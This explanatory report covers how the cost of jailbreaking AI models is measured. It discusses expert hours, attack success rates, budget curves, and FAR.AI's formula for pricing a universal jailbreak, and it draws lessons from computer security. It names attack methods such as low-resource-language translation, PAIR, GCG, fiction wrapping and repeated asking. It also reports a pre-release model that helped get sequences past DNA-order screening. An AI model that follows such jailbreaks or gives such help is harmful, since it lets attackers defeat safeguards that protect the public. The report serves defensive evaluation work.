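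OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks itself, using automated methods and over 700,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or about 80 years on a single chip. With the best universal jailbreak from that search, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI had made further repairs. The institute's experts still found jailbreaks within hours. The two efforts may have faced different versions of the safeguards, so the results don't allow a clean comparison between people and machines. But they show that even a large failed effort with one method can be a poor guide to how much effort a different method will need.

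OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no comparable result from the institute, whose contribution covers the model's alignment and how well people can monitor its reasoning. Instead, four private red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards against jailbreaks. OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked behaviour that its policies forbid, and then checked how much of the model's ability survived. The four organisations found none that met the criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added defences against them. Its staff had privileged access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which may partly explain why they succeeded and the outside organisations didn't.

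Astra also did much better on OpenAI's static jailbreak tests. These are the percentages of attacks that each model resisted:

| Kind of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

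GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.5 but resisted only half as many of the attacks for high-risk biology, which fits the weak link between capability and robustness. Its scores also look very low given that Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak on it in 1,500 tries. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's static tests measure the model's own refusals, while Timm and colleagues attacked the deployed product with its monitors running. For Astra, the scores show that OpenAI has dealt with a known set of attacks, but not how many hours an expert would need to come up with a new one.

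A jailbreak that takes the same number of hours can also be more dangerous on a newer model. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The first part of that threshold is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In a supervised test, Astra broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. If a jailbreak for Astra took six hours, as one did for GPT-5.5, the same effort would give the attacker a model much better at hacking. Safeguards therefore have to improve as models become more capable to keep the risk from rising.

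### When resistance falls

Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't always improve from one release to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that OpenAI noticed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and then adjusted when both new models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly and says the changes partly mitigated the problem. Developers retrain models for many reasons, and a change that makes a model more useful can accidentally weaken its refusals. The number of hours experts need to jailbreak one release is therefore weak evidence about the next.

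SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, found one such weakness before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which models are asked for help getting dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model, including one with the separate biology classifiers switched off, so that only the model's own training could prevent it from helping. In that condition, earlier models had refused all these requests, but the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio points out that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

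SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The versions with full production safeguards had refused everything throughout.

These were direct requests with no jailbreak, so the results don't show how long an attack would take. But they do show a problem with timing attacks only on the whole system. Before the repair, the model's own refusals had almost entirely stopped working on this task, yet with the classifiers on, SecureBio saw 100% refusal both before and after it. A red team timing attacks on the complete system might have noticed no difference if getting past the classifiers took most of its time. But anyone who did get past them would have met almost no resistance from the model itself. The failure would also matter for customers with trusted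 access, since a developer may switch classifiers off for them. Testing each layer separately, as SecureBio did, catches failures that a single result for the whole system can hide.

### Whose hours?

Expert hours are most informative when nearly everything except the safeguard stays the same. Ideally, several people from one team would attack the old and new models in the same month, with the same questions, access, collection of known attacks and rule for what counts as success. If the new model then took five times as long, we could be fairly confident that its safeguards were harder for that team to beat. The published comparisons all fall short of this in some way. For example, OpenAI gave its private testers the monitor's reasoning for GPT-5.6, but for GPT-6 Astra it describes only feedback on which messages the safeguards blocked and at what stage.

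Even a perfect comparison would apply only to experts, and safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with less expertise. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. This seems right, but expert hours can't be converted into novice hours at a fixed rate. Some novices would never succeed, while others could copy a public attack almost as fast as an expert, as may have been possible with the older system the institute tested.

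For a well-equipped group, expert hours may overstate the delay. Seven hours of work could take seven experts an hour or two if they can divide it up, and software can do a growing part of it. Measures of machine effort have the same weakness, because OpenAI says newer automated attackers, such as its own GPT-Red, accomplish more with the same amount of computing. OpenAI put one portion of its automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra at 200,000 chip-hours, compared with 700,000 for GPT-5.6, but the Astra figure is only a partial count.

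The only timing in this record for using someone else's jailbreak comes from the institute's older system, where an expert needed 10 minutes.

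## How is the price of a jailbreak calculated?

Testers can also price a jailbreak in dollars or computing power. Unlike a count of expert hours, a price can include the work that software does. To calculate it, testers need to know how often attacks succeed, and that number is less reliable than it looks.

### Why a success rate isn't enough

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight published attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests. They judged the answers in three ways. The first counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. In the second, an AI model, Qwen3, rated how specific and convincing the answer was. The third used a trained classifier.

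One of the attacks translates the request into a language that models have seen little of, such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96.0% by the phrase search, the highest of the eight attacks, and 2.7% by Qwen3, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's answers to this attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, with no refusal and no harmful help.

The success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. For example, an attack with an independent 1% chance of success on each try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

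Extra tries can also change which attack succeeds most often, as they did in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. On the model Vicuna, an attack that keeps rewording the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that wraps it in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32%. But the rewording attack could collect up to 25 answers per request and the story attack only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both up to five, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, which may explain some of its fall.

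Repeating a request can work without a jailbreak. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when Nguyen and colleagues asked it each of the 50 requests once. When they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, as judged by Qwen3. A rough check by hand put the figure at 42%. Llama 2 is an old, small model, so these results are weak evidence about current products, but they show that trying each request only once can miss most of the harmful answers a patient attacker would get.

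### Success at different budgets

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting a success-versus-budget curve, which plots the share of requests an attacker has jailbroken against the budget used so far. The budget can be measured in tries, dollars, hours or computing power.

For example, suppose two bookshops each sell 100 novels and have a chatbot that shouldn't reveal the endings. Shop A's chatbot has a 5% chance of revealing any ending each time a customer asks. Shop B's has a gap in its safeguards: it reveals the endings of 30 novels 80% of the time, and never reveals the other 70. These are the shares of endings that a customer would expect to get:

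| Tries per novel | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 24% |
| 3 | 14% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 50 | 92% | 30% |

A tester who allows one try per novel would conclude that shop A's chatbot is nearly five times as secure as shop B's, while a tester who allows 50 would conclude that shop B's is three times as secure. Each is right for the number of tries they allow. If the shops ban customers after a few suspicious questions, shop A has the better chatbot because most customers get only a few tries, while shop B's is better if customers can keep asking.

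Which of two real models is harder to break can also depend on the attacker's budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured that budget in computing operations and compared a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. Against an attack called PAIR, in which a second AI model revises the prompt after each refusal, the safety-trained version was easier to break at low budgets and harder at high ones. After ten queries, PAIR had succeeded on 98% of requests to the original and 75% of requests to the safety-trained version.

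The ranking also depended on the type of attack. GCG, which uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that works, did better against the safety-trained version than against the original at every budget, ending at 67% compared with 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, so it didn't prepare the model for strings that look like gibberish.

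The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found that the attack with the highest success rate on one try isn't always the best after many. The paper proposes making a modest number of tries per request, fitting a curve to the results and extrapolating to larger numbers of tries. This requires far fewer tries than testing the full number, but it works only if the curve keeps the same shape beyond the tested range.

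It's hard to decide how to measure an attacker's budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate on a model with 7 billion parameters as on one with half a billion. But the larger model is about 15 times as big, so each step of GCG takes roughly 15 times as much computing on it, regardless of its safeguards. Much of the increase is therefore probably due to the model's size. An attacker who uses a company's hosted model also pays the company's list price rather than paying for the computing directly.

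Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count queries for a different reason. Each query gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. They give a success on the first query a score of 1 and subtract more as the attack uses more queries, up to 0.2. In their tests, PAIR always used its full allowance of 20 rounds, so the adjustment cut all its scores by a fifth, for example from 60% to 48%, and added no information to the original success rate. They also chose the 0.2 maximum themselves and haven't tested how well any detection system works. If a developer published the real chance of a ban per query, testers could use that instead, and the result would capture some of the cost per use that most measures miss.

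### Cost per success

A curve is hard to put in a headline, so testers often reduce it to a single number. *TRACE* uses the cost per success mentioned earlier, the average budget (*b̄*) divided by the success rate (ASR):

*ĉ* = *b̄* / ASR

The paper presents a defence, also called TRACE, that trains a model to look for signs of manipulation across a conversation before it answers. The researchers measure the defence with the Defense Robustness Index, which is the cost per success on the defended model divided by the cost per success on the undefended one. An index of 5 means a success costs the attacker five times as much as it would without the defence.

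The paper's results for AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that gets up to ten attempts per request, show how the calculation works. Against an undefended Llama model, the attack averaged 3.5 attempts per request and succeeded on 90.8% of requests, which is 3.5 / 0.908 ≈ 3.9 attempts per success. Against the same model with TRACE, the attack averaged 8.0 attempts per request and succeeded on 38.3%, which is 8.0 / 0.383 ≈ 20.9 attempts per success. The index is 20.9 / 3.9, or about 5.4.

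The success rate fell by a factor of only 2.4. The index is higher because it also counts the attacker's extra attempts on each request, including requests that never worked.

The index becomes unstable when the success rate gets close to zero. The paper's most impressive results are against an attack called ICON, which succeeded on 86.7% of requests to the undefended model. TRACE trains the model in two stages, and the researchers tested it on 120 requests after each stage. The first two rows below show their results, and the last two show what the index would have been with one success or none if the attacker's budget had stayed about the same.

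| Successes in 120 requests | Success rate | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (after the first stage) | 2.5% | 82.9 |
| 2 (after both stages) | 1.7% | 121.9 |
| 1 | 0.8% | about 244 |
| 0 | 0% | infinite |

The difference between 83 and 122 comes from a single request. With two successes in 120, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%, which would put the index between roughly 35 and 1,000. We can be confident that TRACE made ICON much more expensive, but not that the second stage of training helped. The fully trained model's index was much lower against the other six attacks, ranging from 3.1 to 11.9, but these figures are more reliable because successes were more common.

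The researchers measure the cost of some attacks in turns of conversation and of others in whole attempts or rounds of a search. Dividing by the cost on the undefended model removes the units, which makes the indices look comparable. But the index doesn't show which attack takes the least effort on the defended model, which is what an attacker wants to know. An attack whose cost rose twelvefold may still take less effort than one whose cost rose threefold.

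A model can also have a high index because it refuses too much. The researchers trained a variant of TRACE with a simpler reward and without examples of sensitive but harmless conversations. The X-Teaming attack succeeded on 0.8% of requests to this variant, compared with 20.8% for the full version, so the variant's index would be at least 25 times as high. But in one test the variant refused 36.7% of harmless prompts, while the full version refused 7.0%.

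### FAR.AI's formula

Under cost per success, an attacker pays separately for each harmful answer. For its AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI instead estimates what an attacker would pay to find one universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who has a large pool of candidate jailbreaks and tests them one at a time in random order. The attacker first tries each candidate on 8 harmful requests and discards it unless it works on at least 4. Candidates that pass get a full test of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that works on at least 75% of them.

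The expected cost is the product of four numbers:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

The price per attempt comes from the length of the messages and the developer's price list. In an invented example, let it be $0.05.

The average number of attempts per candidate depends on what share of candidates pass the screen. The attacker makes 8 attempts on every candidate and another 95 on each one that passes, because the first 8 can count towards the full test of 103. If 10% pass, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, which cost $0.875.

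The price also depends on how many candidates the attacker has to test. If 1 in 200 is universal, the attacker tests 200 on average to find one, which costs 200 × $0.875 = $175. In the real calculation, Timm and colleagues estimate each candidate's probability of passing both tests rather than sorting candidates into good and bad. They then divide the number of candidates by the sum of those probabilities to get the average number the attacker has to test.

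Finally, the redundancy factor raises the price if the jailbreaks that work are near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues measure how many building blocks each pair has in common. For two jailbreaks that work equally well, the factor is 1 if they share no building blocks, 1.5 if half of all the building blocks they use appear in both, and 2 if they are identical. In the example, a factor of 1.5 raises the price from $175 to $262.50.

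It isn't clear that the redundancy factor belongs in an estimate of what an attacker spends. Timm and colleagues argue that near-copies are harder to find than unrelated jailbreaks, just as one slightly bigger needle in a haystack is harder to find than hundreds of scattered ones. But an attacker who draws candidates at random will hit five near-copies as often as five unrelated jailbreaks, so the attacker in the example would spend $175 on average, not $263. The factor makes more sense as a measure of how exposed the model is. Five near-copies probably exploit one weakness, which the developer could fix with one patch and which an attacker with a different pool of candidates might not find.

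Timm and colleagues' full test needs 103 requests to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing the worse one and a 20% chance of rejecting the better one. Halving the gap to 5 percentage points would take about four times as many requests. A real attacker might accept less certainty. For example, someone who needs twenty answers could start using any jailbreak that worked on all of its first 8 requests and skip the other 95.

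The price is also an average, and how much an attacker actually spends depends a lot on luck. In the example, about one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within the first 21 candidates and spend about $18. About one in twenty would spend $525 on 600 candidates and still not have found one.

### What the four models cost

Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 with the 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-chosen ones described earlier. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they used their own screen. They tried every combination on 8 requests per domain, those that worked on at least half on 24 more, and those that passed this second stage on all 72. The threshold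 for a universal jailbreak was the usual 75%.

The prices below are what an attacker using random search would expect to pay, either with the cheap screen or with the full test run on every candidate.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
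| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cybersecurity | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the price was more than $14,200 in all five domains, because no universal jailbreak turned up.

In the domains where there was a jailbreak to find, finding it cost about 5 to 11 times as much without the screen. The models, safeguards and pool of jailbreaks were the same in both cases, so the price depends on the attacker's method as well as the model. Timm and colleagues call a safeguard weak if the price is under $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. By these bands, Gemini's cybersecurity safeguards are moderate if the attacker screens and strong otherwise.

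An attacker could pay even less by using a screen of 3 requests instead of 8. When Timm and colleagues recalculated the prices with the smaller screen, the median across the five domains fell from $164 to $122 for Grok and from $393 to $285 for Gemini. With a screen of 30 requests, it rose to $323 and $979. Grok was the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini the second cheapest under every setting they tried, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

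FAR.AI also publishes lower prices from the same tests. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 as $58 overall and $24 for cybersecurity, although the formula gives $206 for cybersecurity. The lower prices seem to come from dividing everything Timm and colleagues spent by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. At $58 each, the 63 random combinations that worked on Grok come to about $3,650. This simpler calculation doesn't correct for near-copies or include a 103-request test.

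The announcement contrasts Grok's $58 with more than $14,000 for the two strongest models, a gap of over 240 times. But the two figures come from different calculations. If we use the formula's prices for both, the gap is at least 69 to 139 times, depending on the domain. That is still large enough that anyone choosing between the models on security would reach the same conclusion.

### What "more than $14,200" means

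The figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound based on the number of candidates tested. If a tester tries 1,000 random candidates and none works, the true share that work could be anywhere from zero to about 3 in 1,000, since even at 3 in 1,000 the tester would have a 5% chance of finding none. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that share, an attacker would need to test about 333 candidates on average to find one that works, and the cost of testing them is the lower bound.

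With the prices from the invented example, 333 candidates at $0.875 each come to about $292. If the tester tries 10,000 candidates and again finds nothing, the lower bound rises to about $2,920. The safeguards haven't changed, so a model with no known jailbreak can get a higher figure simply because its tester had more money.

The first lower bound, $292, is also barely above $263, the price of jailbreaking the model on which 1 in 200 candidates worked. A mere 1,000 tries can all fail on a model that is impossible to jailbreak, but also on one that is nearly as easy to jailbreak as the $263 model.

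Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 lower bound wherever they found no jailbreak, regardless of the model or whether the attacker screened. The formula would normally give different lower bounds, because some models cost more per attempt and screening saves attempts, so the researchers seem to have used one shared figure. We can't use that figure to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak, or whether either is harder than Grok 4.5 in biology.

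The lower bound applies to the average cost, so even if it is correct, a lucky attacker could also pay much less. If 3 in 1,000 candidates work, about one attacker in ten will find a universal jailbreak for a tenth of the average cost or less.

Results like this are called "censored", meaning that the test ended before the event being measured occurred. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, because they know only that these patients survived for at least the length of the trial. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a standard method from medicine, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, to work out how many attack strategies it takes to get illicit help from AI agents. The calculation at each step includes only the requests still in the test.

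Suppose a tester starts with ten requests, and the first strategy breaks two of them. The tester then runs out of time for four of the remaining eight, and the second strategy breaks one of the other four. The method estimates that 80% of requests survive the first strategy and 75% of those survive the second, so 60% survive both. Counting the seven unbroken requests would give 70%, because it treats the four abandoned requests as having survived the second strategy, which was never tried on them.

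Whichever method testers use, the price applies only to the attacks in their pool. An attacker with better ideas may find a jailbreak for much less than $14,200. This has already happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers, reports a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 are another example, although its experts had inside access.

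All four models did well in biology, perhaps because developers have worked hardest on it, but the automated judges that scored the answers were also least reliable there. When FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, they found the judges had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the judges missed a third of successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% bar.

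The judges probably missed borderline answers more often than detailed ones, and ten of the expert's combinations did pass the bar in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Even so, missed successes raise the calculated price, and they may have hidden some universal jailbreaks. The judges rarely made the opposite mistake, counting only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes.

### What the price leaves out

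Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. They left out adaptive ones, which can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards, because running a new search for every combination would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is meant to show whether a model meets a minimum standard. It is deliberately not the hardest test possible, and a model can pass it and still be insecure.

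The price is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so it also leaves out the skilled work of collecting the building blocks and writing software to combine and score them. According to FAR.AI's announcement, a person could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with a web search, but someone starting from nothing would still have to adapt and combine them. Timm and colleagues say that for such an attacker, the prices are useful for comparing models but aren't absolute.

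The listed price assumes random search, so an expert might pay less. On Grok 4.5, someone with the judgement of FAR.AI's expert would need to test only about a twelfth as many candidates. The saving in dollars would be smaller, because better candidates pass the screen more often and go on to the expensive full test.

FAR.AI's judges checked whether answers were specific, relevant and detailed, but not whether they were accurate, so an attacker who pays $102 may get confident instructions that don't work. Timm and colleagues point to evidence that jailbreaks do less damage to the answers of more capable models, and they plan to test for this in later versions. The current price is for getting a model to comply, and getting correct help could cost more.

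The tests also used the companies' programming interfaces, and the formula has no term for losing an account or attracting police attention. A search like the one in the example would send about 3,500 harmful requests to one company before it succeeded. If the company banned each account after 100 requests, the attacker would need about 35 accounts, and getting them could easily cost more than the $175 in fees.

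## What has computer security learned from measuring attackers' costs?

In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed an idea from physical security: designers should compare the cost of getting past a mechanism, its "work factor", with a potential attacker's resources.

Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without a break to try them all, so the password might be good enough against a person typing. A computer trying a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

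But Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principle applied only imperfectly to computers. Many systems have no password-like secret that an attacker could eventually guess. To break into one of these, an attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or find a mistake in the program, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take.

The work factor suits encryption because the defender knows how many keys there are to search and that each takes the same effort to test. The estimate still depends on nobody finding a shortcut, but if researchers have studied a published cipher for decades without finding one, that is good evidence that nobody will.

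A jailbreak is more like a bug in a program. Nobody can list all the prompts that might work, and one good idea can save an attacker thousands of tries. The prices Timm and colleagues calculated resemble work factors only because the researchers fixed the pool of candidates in advance.

Part of the cost of a jailbreak may also come from the attacker not knowing how the defenses work. Saltzer and Schroeder advise against relying on a secret design, because it is unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret. OpenAI showed the UK AI Security Institute's testers its monitoring policy for GPT-5.6. If that policy leaked, outsiders might find the model much easier to jailbreak.

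### The cracking of DES

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its keys are 56 bits long, so there are 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. In the 1990s, officials claimed that decrypting a single message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, built a machine to prove them wrong. In July 1998, it found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. The machine cost less than $250,000 and took less than a year to build.

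Anyone who knew the speed of the EFF's machine could have predicted roughly how long the search would take. It tested 88 billion keys a second, so trying all of them would take about 9.5 days, and finding the right one would take half that on average. The EFF was a little lucky and found it after trying about a quarter of the keys.

According to Rambus, a chip company, most of the $250,000 went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost less. If the first machine ran all year, it would find about 77 keys, at an average cost of about $3,200 each plus electricity.

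The time and money needed to break DES kept changing:

| Date | Method | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | Tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet | 39 days |
| July 1998 | The EFF's machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | The EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |
| July 2012 | An online service open to the public | About 24 hours |

A later EFF page reports the January 1999 record, and WordDisk's *Deep Crack* describes the 2012 service. The service was no faster than the 1999 record, but by then the attacker didn't need to build a machine or recruit 100,000 volunteers.

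The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie pointed out another difference between the first two methods. A huge internet collaboration can't be hidden, so nobody could use one to read real secret messages, but a machine can run unnoticed in a private room. The EFF therefore removed the risk of being noticed as well as cutting the time, and comparing 39 days with 56 hours shows only the time saved.

The defenders could easily respond by using longer keys. Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. The contest's hidden message was "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". Searching all the 128-bit keys would take the EFF's machine about 10^20 years. AI developers have no equivalent of a longer key, and a stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests.

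Cryptographers had known for years that DES keys were too short, and anyone could calculate the cost of breaking them, yet between a third and a half of encryption products still offered DES shortly before the EFF cracked it. If a developer reports the cost of attacking its model, users need to know when that cost was measured and how fast it is likely to fall.

### Cost to break

Software has no key length from which to calculate the cost of breaking it, so Stuart Schechter (2002) proposed measuring that cost in money. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* defines a system's cost to break as the lowest amount anyone would expect to spend on finding and exploiting a flaw in it.

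Suppose a browser company offers $20,000 for a flaw in a rival's browser, and somebody sells it one. A criminal could presumably have bought the flaw for the same price, so the cost to break the rival's browser is at most $20,000. The company also offers $50,000 for every new flaw in its own browser and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than $50,000 would profit by reporting it, so the cost to break the company's browser should be at least $50,000. The company can now claim that its browser is harder to break than its rival's.

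The upper bound is more reliable because somebody delivered a flaw. The lower bound assumes that enough skilled people know about the offer, have time to try, and have no better offer from a criminal or a spy agency. It also assumes that each repair works. If the reports stop because researchers are bored or busy, the company will overestimate its security.

Schechter also warned about reuse. A system with a cost to break of $1,000 can protect $100 from a thief, but not if the thief can use the same flaw to steal $100 ten times or more. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out how much a reusable flaw is worth. In their simplest model, a thief robs one similar victim after another until somebody discovers and patches the flaw. The flaw's value to the thief is

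*V* = (*s* · *L* − *k* · *P*) / *d*

where *s* is the chance that a theft succeeds, *L* is the loot, *k* is the chance of a conviction, *P* is the cost of the punishment, and *d* is the chance that a theft leads to a patch.

For example, suppose each victim has $10,000 and each theft succeeds 80% of the time. Each theft also carries a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $100,000, so the average profit per theft is $8,000 − $1,000 = $7,000. If each theft has a 5% chance of leading to a patch, the thief can expect 20 thefts, and the flaw is worth $140,000. Spending $50,000 to find it would therefore be a good investment, even though no victim has more than $10,000.

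Defenders can halve the flaw's value to $70,000 by doubling the chance of a patch to 10%, without making the flaw any harder to find. A higher chance of a patch would also lower the value of a universal jailbreak, even if experts still needed seven hours to find one.

### What do exploit prices measure?

An exploit is a working method for using a flaw to attack a system, and breaking into a modern phone usually takes a chain of several exploits. Companies pay researchers to report exploits so that they can fix the flaws. Brokers buy exploits for customers such as governments, who want the flaws to stay unfixed.

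In 2025, Apple (2025) doubled its top reward to $2 million, for a chain that takes over an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. Bonuses can bring this to more than $5 million. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026) lists what the broker Crowdfense was offering as of early 2026. These are some of the two buyers' offers:

| Target | Buyer | Offer |
|---|---|---|
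| iPhone, no click | Apple | $2 million before bonuses |
| iPhone, no click | Crowdfense | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, no click | Crowdfense | $5 million |
| Chrome browser, one click | Crowdfense | $2–3 million |
| Apple's browser engine, one click | Apple | Up to $300,000, or $1 million for deeper access |

Prices have risen a lot. In 2019 another broker, Zerodium, offered up to $2.5 million for an Android chain and $2 million for an iPhone one, according to Security Affairs' *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive*. Zerodium said its Android price was high because Google and Samsung had made their phones much harder to break into. Apple also says its newer defences make exploits slower and more expensive to develop. Better defences probably explain much of the rise.

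However, demand affects prices too. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million. SecurityWeek reports that the broker attributed the increase to "high demand on the market". Phones can't have become a hundred times harder to break into overnight. CPO Magazine suggests that the broker may never have intended to pay that much, that phones may have become harder targets, or that the Russian government may have been willing to overpay. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price, because its value depends on what a particular buyer can do with it.

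*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) classifies brokers' price lists as offers, not sales. In one of its better-documented sales, the security firm Azimuth received $900,000 for getting into an iPhone in the San Bernardino terrorism case. In Schechter's terms, a sale gives an upper bound on what an exploit cost to obtain. A $20 million offer that nobody accepts gives no upper bound, and it gives a lower bound only if people who could have supplied the exploit were willing to deal with the broker.

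Companies also change their rewards for reasons of their own, so a reward can rise or fall without a matching change in how hard the product is to attack. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled the typical reward for medium, high and critical flaws in its software. OpenAI wanted to attract more researchers. Intel has stopped paying for reports, and a Russian article, *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty* (Antipov, 2026), blames AI for ruining such programmes.

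### Mass attackers and targeted attackers

Most people have poor online security, yet most get through the year unharmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes this to the cost of attacking many people. Somebody's bank password might be their dog's name, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Suppose a thief tries to get into a million people's accounts by guessing their dog's name as the password. The guess is right for one person in a hundred, and the thief can take $2,000 from one in ten of those accounts. The thief makes an average of 0.01 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $2 per person targeted.

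| | Finding a name costs $1 | Finding a name costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a million names | $1 million | $5 million |
| Income from 1,000 accounts | $2 million | $2 million |
| Result | $1 million profit | $3 million loss |

If everyone makes their dog's name slightly harder to find, the thief can no longer make a profit, even though anyone with the right name can still get into the same 1,000 accounts. But to a spy who would pay $50,000 to read one politician's email, a 1% chance of success is worth $500, so the spy will hardly care whether finding the dog's name costs $1 or $5.

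Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, separates attacks that scale from those that don't. If an attack scales, as spam does, doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. If each victim takes some work, the cost grows in proportion to the number of victims, so the attacker needs a cheap way to tell which people are worth attacking, which can be hard to find. For example, if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as in the population as a whole.

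Herley therefore recommends defences that turn scalable attacks into non-scalable ones. For example, some operating systems randomise where programs sit in a computer's memory, so an exploit that works on one machine may fail on another. Such a defence raises *c*, the cost per use in the cost formula. Even a small rise in *c* can wipe out the profit of someone who needs thousands of harmful answers, such as a scammer.

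Herley's argument covers only criminals who want money, and he leaves other attackers to future research. Someone who wants one dangerous answer rather than money is more like a spy than a thief. Jailbreaking a model once may be worth a lot to them, so they could accept a cost that would make a scam unprofitable.

Criminals also have to turn access into money, which Herley thinks is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money, and stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of what is in the accounts. A jailbreak is likewise only one step towards causing harm. Someone who gets instructions for making a weapon still has to make it, and the difficulty of the remaining steps affects how useful the jailbreak is.

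### The cheapest way in

When a determined attacker has one target, the defender's total spending matters less than the cheapest route left open. Security researchers call this weakest-link security. Herley quotes a textbook's advice that defenders should expect an intruder to use "any available means of penetration".

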